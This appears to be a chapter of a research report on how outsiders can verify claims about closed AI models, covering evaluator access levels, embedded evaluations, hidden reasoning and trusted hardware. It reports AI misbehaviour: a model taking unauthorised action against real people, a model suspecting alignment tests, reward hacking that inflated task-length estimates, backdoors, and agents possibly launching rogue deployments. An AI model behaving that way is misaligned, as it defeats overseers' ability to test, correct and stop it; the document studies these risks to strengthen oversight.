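Michaelov and colleagues illustrate the lack of information about closed models with a story in which Marissa forgets her pillow on a camping trip and fills an old sweater with something instead. A model that understands the physical world should give "leaves" a higher probability than "water", even if neither is its first choice. With an open-weight model, a researcher can look up both probabilities. Users of a closed model can only ask it which word is better, which tests whether it can answer a question about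 the sentence. Larger and more heavily fine-tuned models tend to be better at such questions, so the answers may overstate how well closed models understand the physical world.

They advise researchers to use an open-weight model whenever possible, and say reviewers could reject a paper that doesn't justify using a closed one. They do not accept high reported performance as sufficient justification, because outsiders can't reliably compare closed models.

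The opposing argument is that many people need to know about the most widely used and most capable systems in particular. Michaelov and colleagues partly agree. They say studies of how AI affects people and society should generally use the systems people actually use, and that a single documented case of harm can matter even if nobody can repeat it. Safety researchers have an even stronger reason to study closed systems. When AISI investigated why Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised action against real people, replaying the run on an open-weight model would have shown only how that other model behaved.

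In reruns, both Epoch AI and Gupta and colleagues came close to many developers' scores for closed models, so outsiders can measure these models reliably while the same version remains available. This suggests that Michaelov and colleagues are too pessimistic about simple measurement. Their warning is more convincing for explanations, because matching a closed model's score does not show what produced it.

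Switching to open-weight models would have prevented the withdrawn-model problem in five of the 18 papers Angermeir and colleagues examined, but not the missing files or broken code. Open weights also don't show whether the test questions were in the training data. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) checked 41 model releases against 24 requirements for disclosing how developers pretrained them. Open-weight releases met about 5 on average, while more fully open ones met about 16.

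Better reporting helps with both kinds of model. *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, 2026) offers a consensus list. A checklist can get researchers to record the model version, date, prompts and settings, which many of the software-engineering papers left out. However, researchers can report only what they know, and providers of closed models rarely disclose the hardware, the serving software or the hidden parts of the prompt.

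## What access do independent evaluators get, and what can they check with it?

Some independent evaluators get more access to a closed model than its customers do. Developers may give them early versions of the model, its private reasoning or internal test records, usually under an agreement about what they can publish. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose a shared way to describe these arrangements, with separate categories for what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it and how much time they have.

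### Levels of access

With black-box access, an evaluator can send prompts and read the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal numbers, such as token probabilities, and the ability to fine-tune the model. White-box access adds the rest of the internals, including activations and gradients. Even then, the weights can stay on the developer's servers, because evaluators can work through an API or on the developer's premises.

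Charnock and colleagues define three levels, AL1 to AL3, each combining model access, information and time. The table compares them with ordinary API use, and its last column gives examples of claims an outsider could test with each.

| Access | Model | Information | Time | Claims an outsider can test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API | The released model with its safeguards | Whatever the developer publishes | After release | The product gets a certain score or behaves in a certain way |
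| AL1 | Early access, training checkpoints, raw reasoning, a version without safety training, and a switch for the safety filters | System prompt, available tools, topics in the training data, list of safeguards | At least 20 working days | The model can do a task with its safeguards off; the safeguards stop simple attacks |
| AL2 | AL1 plus fine-tuning, sampling settings, token probabilities and the filters' responses | AL1 plus deployment settings and a detailed description of the developer's test methods | At least 20 working days | A score holds under the developer's own settings; the model still fails after fine-tuning meant to help it succeed |
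| AL3 | AL2 plus activations, gradients and direct access to the filters | AL2 plus a breakdown of the training data, the scaffold's design, and full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 working days | A low score reflects real inability; the developer's published results match its records |

Deeper levels of access matter most for claims that a model cannot do something. A single success through an API shows that a model can carry out a cyberattack, but a failure might only mean that the evaluator used the wrong prompt. Fine-tuning and access to internals give evaluators more ways to bring out a hidden ability, so if the model still fails, that is better evidence that it lacks the ability.

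More of one kind of access doesn't make up for a lack of another. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour. Evaluators who can only prompt the model would struggle to find one, even with the full training dataset. Extra documents are also of little use to an evaluator who has only a week to read them. Sometimes the information is a single assurance, as when OpenAI confirmed to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own.

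Token probabilities can make scores more precise. If a model answers a multiple-choice question with a single letter, an evaluator can look up the probability it gave the correct letter instead of asking many times. This removes *W*, the variation within questions, from Miller's variance formula. In the earlier GPQA-Diamond example, it would lower the standard error of a single pass from 2.8 points to 2.2. The method helps less with reasoning models, because the probability of the final letter depends on the reasoning the model happened to write first.

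Even AL3 would not let an outsider rebuild a model, because it includes a description of the training data but not the full data or the training code. None of the levels covers the chips and kernels, so an outsider could not expect to get the same output token for token.

### Hidden reasoning, short deadlines and cost

Customers usually can't see a model's raw reasoning, which can change how a result should be interpreted. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a test by Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models. Apollo made GPT-5.5 believe that high scores might lead its developer to remove some of its abilities or block its release. The model still answered almost every question correctly, which suggests it was not underperforming on purpose. But in 52% of these samples, its reasoning showed signs that it suspected an alignment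 test, compared with none in the control samples. Apollo could not have learned from the answers alone that the model might have been behaving well because it suspected a test.

OpenAI has given METR and Apollo access to reasoning traces since GPT-5. Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators also need white-box access, because a deceptive model that recognises tests could behave well during them and differently after release.

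Someone with an ordinary account faces further limits. Safeguards can hide what the model can do, and rate limits may allow too few runs for a statistically useful result. Questions about weapons or hacking can also look like misuse and may break the provider's terms of use. Evaluators with formal agreements worry about retaliation too. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for protection from retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that continues after an unflattering finding.

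Evaluators often have little time to test a model before its release. Apollo and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less can find obvious weaknesses but usually can't design new tests or rerun failed ones. During a longer evaluation, though, the developer may change the model and release a version that no outside evaluator has tested.

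Outsiders may never get to test some models, because developers use them only internally. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the most severe risks could arise during internal use, long before release. It says recent incidents, including one involving the model-sharing site Hugging Face, began much earlier in development, so testing the final version could not have caught them.

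Then there is the cost. When AISI increased its budget for tests on simulated computer networks from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. An outsider who could afford only the smaller budget would have underestimated the model. OpenAI's playbook therefore recommends describing such scores as lower bounds and considering the expected cost of each success:

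expected cost per success = cost per attempt / success rate

If an attempt costs $100 and 5% of attempts succeed, one success costs $2,000 on average. Many attackers could afford that, so a 5% success rate may be less reassuring than it looks.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In 2026, several developers began to let evaluators examine their internal systems and records. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR studied whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they could plausibly start a small one, but could not make it highly robust against attempts to stop it.

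METR acknowledged that any company could have left the pilot without the public knowing. It also said that it pushed back only on the more serious redactions, left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and avoided comparing companies. The report is therefore a poor source for judging which developer is safest.

In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". METR used this access to write *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI is speeding up AI research at the company. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could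 help other developers move faster.

As part of the same work, METR reviewed Anthropic's own assessment of these risks in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of July 15 were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR could question the company's judgement because it had seen internal data, but readers have much less information for deciding who was right.

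A company can give evaluators less access and also hold more formal power over what they publish. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, a METR review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-level access on September 12. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, announced pilots with four organisations:

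- **Apollo Research** has six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to subvert their developers' controls. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the access as "scoped".
- **Transluce**, a research lab, is spending six weeks on site. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it will examine how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score through a shortcut).
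- **METR** plans to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, using checkpoints and training records.
- **Goodfire**, which studies the inner workings of models, will analyse model internals, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

These pilots go beyond what was available in January, when Charnock and colleagues knew of no external evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model or had more than 20 working days. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that they still fall short of the access Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the programme as much more restrictive than that.

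| Evaluation | What the evaluators can see | The developer's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR, pilot with four companies | Each company's most capable internal models, with raw reasoning, and other private information | Companies could redact their own information or leave silently, but had no right to approve the final report |
| Jurkovic and colleagues, Anthropic | An internal risk report | Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but did neither |
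| METR, Anthropic | Extensive private data | Anthropic could redact private information; METR could disclose that it had done so and whether this affected its findings |
| Apollo Research, OpenAI | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring records | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo also can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication. A delay can protect the public if the problem is a security flaw, but a second evaluator may then have only the repaired system to test.

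### When is access enough?

*In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (Brookings, 2026) considers how to make the results of evaluators' access useful, since access alone does not settle what they have to show.

OpenAI's playbook is mostly about testing models. It recommends that evaluators state whether they are estimating the most a model can do, comparing models under equal conditions, or testing safeguards, since each aim needs a different harness. It also recommends that their reports give the exact system, tools, budget and number of attempts, and explain how they checked for problems such as refusals, leaked answers and deliberate underperformance. An outsider with this information would have a good chance of repeating the test, but the playbook makes its disclosure "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns".

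It also suggests that OpenAI's open-source Codex could be the shared harness for comparing coding agents. This would make tests easier to repeat but might favour OpenAI's models, which scored higher in Codex than in the standard scaffold when the Center for AI Safety tried both.

METR is asking for evidence of another kind. In its proposal for assessing the risk that developers lose control of AI, METR focuses on three things:

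- what a developer's internal incidents reveal, and whether training may be hiding signs of worse misalignment;
- whether internal agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them;
- how much AI is speeding up the developer's own progress.

Evaluators can't get much of the evidence they need through a public API, because it is in company records. Checking those records is more like a financial audit than rerunning a benchmark, and depends more on the evaluator's judgement. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although developers give it model access and tokens.

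Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and companies rarely make safety claims precise enough to verify. Publishing the evidence would let other researchers debate the methods. In Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), evaluators instead try to verify or disprove specific safety claims by the developer. The two ideas are compatible, but under Apollo's, readers would have to rely on the evaluator if the developer redacted the evidence.

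Developers have reasons to withhold some information. Anthropic says that certain information could help malicious actors, and that details of its computing and training are commercially sensitive. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators who work with several companies could accidentally carry know-how from one to another.

A model's scores for all possible next tokens can reveal a trade secret about its design. The model calculates these scores by multiplying a shorter list of internal numbers by a fixed matrix. If the list has 4,096 entries and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, the scores can vary in only about 4,096 independent directions. Someone who collects complete sets of scores for enough prompts can count those directions and learn the length of the list.

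Evaluators are also targets for attackers. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its API keys for public models in March and tried but failed to reach its internal data in May. METR believes they got no sensitive information but considers both incidents near misses. Charnock and colleagues recommend precautions such as temporary accounts, activity logs and on-site work, and argue that developers could already provide AL2 access with these in place. The AI Evaluator Forum would allow redactions to protect trade secrets, privacy and security, but only through a time-limited process.

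Whether companies act on what evaluators find is a separate question. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) collected 1,120 findings from 449 outside evaluations, and 179 of the findings met its criteria for significant risk. For 154 of these (86%), it found no specific and proportionate public response, such as a new safeguard that the company linked to the finding.

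The figure could overstate how often companies ignore evaluators, because a company may fix a problem without announcing it or crediting anyone. But an outsider can't confirm a silent fix, and anyone who reruns the original test and gets a better result won't know whether the developer fixed the problem or the first evaluator made a mistake. (Casper, one of the study's authors, also co-wrote the proposal for access levels and has long argued for deeper access.)

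GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026), which Charnock and Casper also co-wrote, recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and clear procedures for raising serious concerns. Regular reports would at least make it easier to see whether a problem had persisted.

### What the EU code and the White House accord require

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. Charnock and colleagues interpret appropriate access as at least black-box access before release. Under the code, 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations. Evaluation teams must also receive the system prompt, training data, test sets and past results where these are relevant to the risk and the test. The meaning of "appropriate" is still open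 to dispute, and Charnock and colleagues expect the standard to change over time.

None of these provisions requires that a second team be able to repeat the first team's results. That would take a preserved model version, a full record of the test, and permission to share both.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments. Anthropic describes one of them as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could keep this pledge even if nobody else could repeat the auditor's work.

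### Checking results without handing over the weights

Developers want to keep their models private, and evaluators have secrets too. If a developer sees the test questions, it could train on them, deliberately or by accident. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, call this a mutual privacy problem and define it with sets. Let P(M) be what the model's owner wants to keep private and R(E) what the evaluator needs from the owner. Let P(E) and R(M) be the same for the evaluator's secrets and the owner's needs. The problem exists when both overlaps contain something:

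P(M) ∩ R(E) ≠ ∅ and P(E) ∩ R(M) ≠ ∅

An evaluator may need token probabilities that the developer wants to hide, while the developer may want to see the secret questions behind a damaging result. Ordinary API testing protects the developer's secrets much better than the evaluator's, because every question passes through the developer's servers. Bucknall and colleagues say this is why OpenAI's o3 was tested only on the semi-private version of ARC-AGI, not the fully secret one.

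Trusted hardware, the sealed part of a chip described earlier, could protect both sides:

1. The developer encrypts the weights, and the evaluator encrypts the questions.
2. The chip issues a signed statement identifying the program it is running.
3. If this is the program they agreed on, both sides release their keys to the chip.
4. The program runs the test and returns only the agreed output, such as a score and a code identifying the weights.

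Charnock and colleagues caution that such tools still need to become more efficient for large computations and easier to operate. Limiting the output to a score can also hide reward hacking. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after people reviewed the runs and found that some successes came from reward hacking. A sealed test that returned only the score would have given the higher figure.

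With the full transcript of each run, outsiders can look for shortcuts, correct the marking and recalculate the score without access to the model. But they can't tell how often the model would do the same thing again, or whether the developer selected the runs it released.

To answer both questions, evaluators need later access to the same version. Charnock and colleagues argue that stable access would let other evaluators repeat runs and make it harder for developers to publish only their best runs. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving every version an arbitrary code, which would identify the model without revealing anything about it. A developer could still attach one code to two different models, so outsiders would need something like the chip's signed statement to trust the code. Anthropic already preserves the weights of its retired models, but evaluators would need to be able to run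 those models to replicate results.

When a test needs internals that the developer of a closed model won't share, evaluators can run it on an open-weight model instead. This works well for checking the method. If a technique for detecting deliberate underperformance fails on an open-weight model trained to underperform, evaluators have little reason to trust it on a closed model. If it succeeds, they still need to try it on the closed model, which may behave differently. In Chang and colleagues' tests, even small models pretrained on the same dataset differed in which prompts they refused. An open-weight model from another company, with different data and safety training, may be even less useful for predicting what a closed model will refuse.

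### A proof from an unreleased model

Outsiders can check some outputs without any access to the model. For example, a developer might announce that an unreleased model has settled an open problem in mathematics, and publish the proof in a formal language that a program called a proof checker can read. The developer would be claiming both that the problem is settled and that the model settled it.

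Mathematicians can check the result without using the model. They can run a proof checker on the formal proof to test whether each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps, and read the formal statement to make sure it expresses the original problem.

The claim that the model found the proof is harder to check, because outsiders can't repeat the experiment without access to the model. The proof would look the same whether the model succeeded on every attempt or once in 1,000, and whether or not researchers gave it useful hints. The developer could clarify this by releasing the prompts, the full transcripts and the number of failed attempts.

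For a fair rerun, evaluators would need the version of the model that found the proof and enough computing time to run it repeatedly without internet access. A version released later could have learned the published proof if its training continued after the proof came out.
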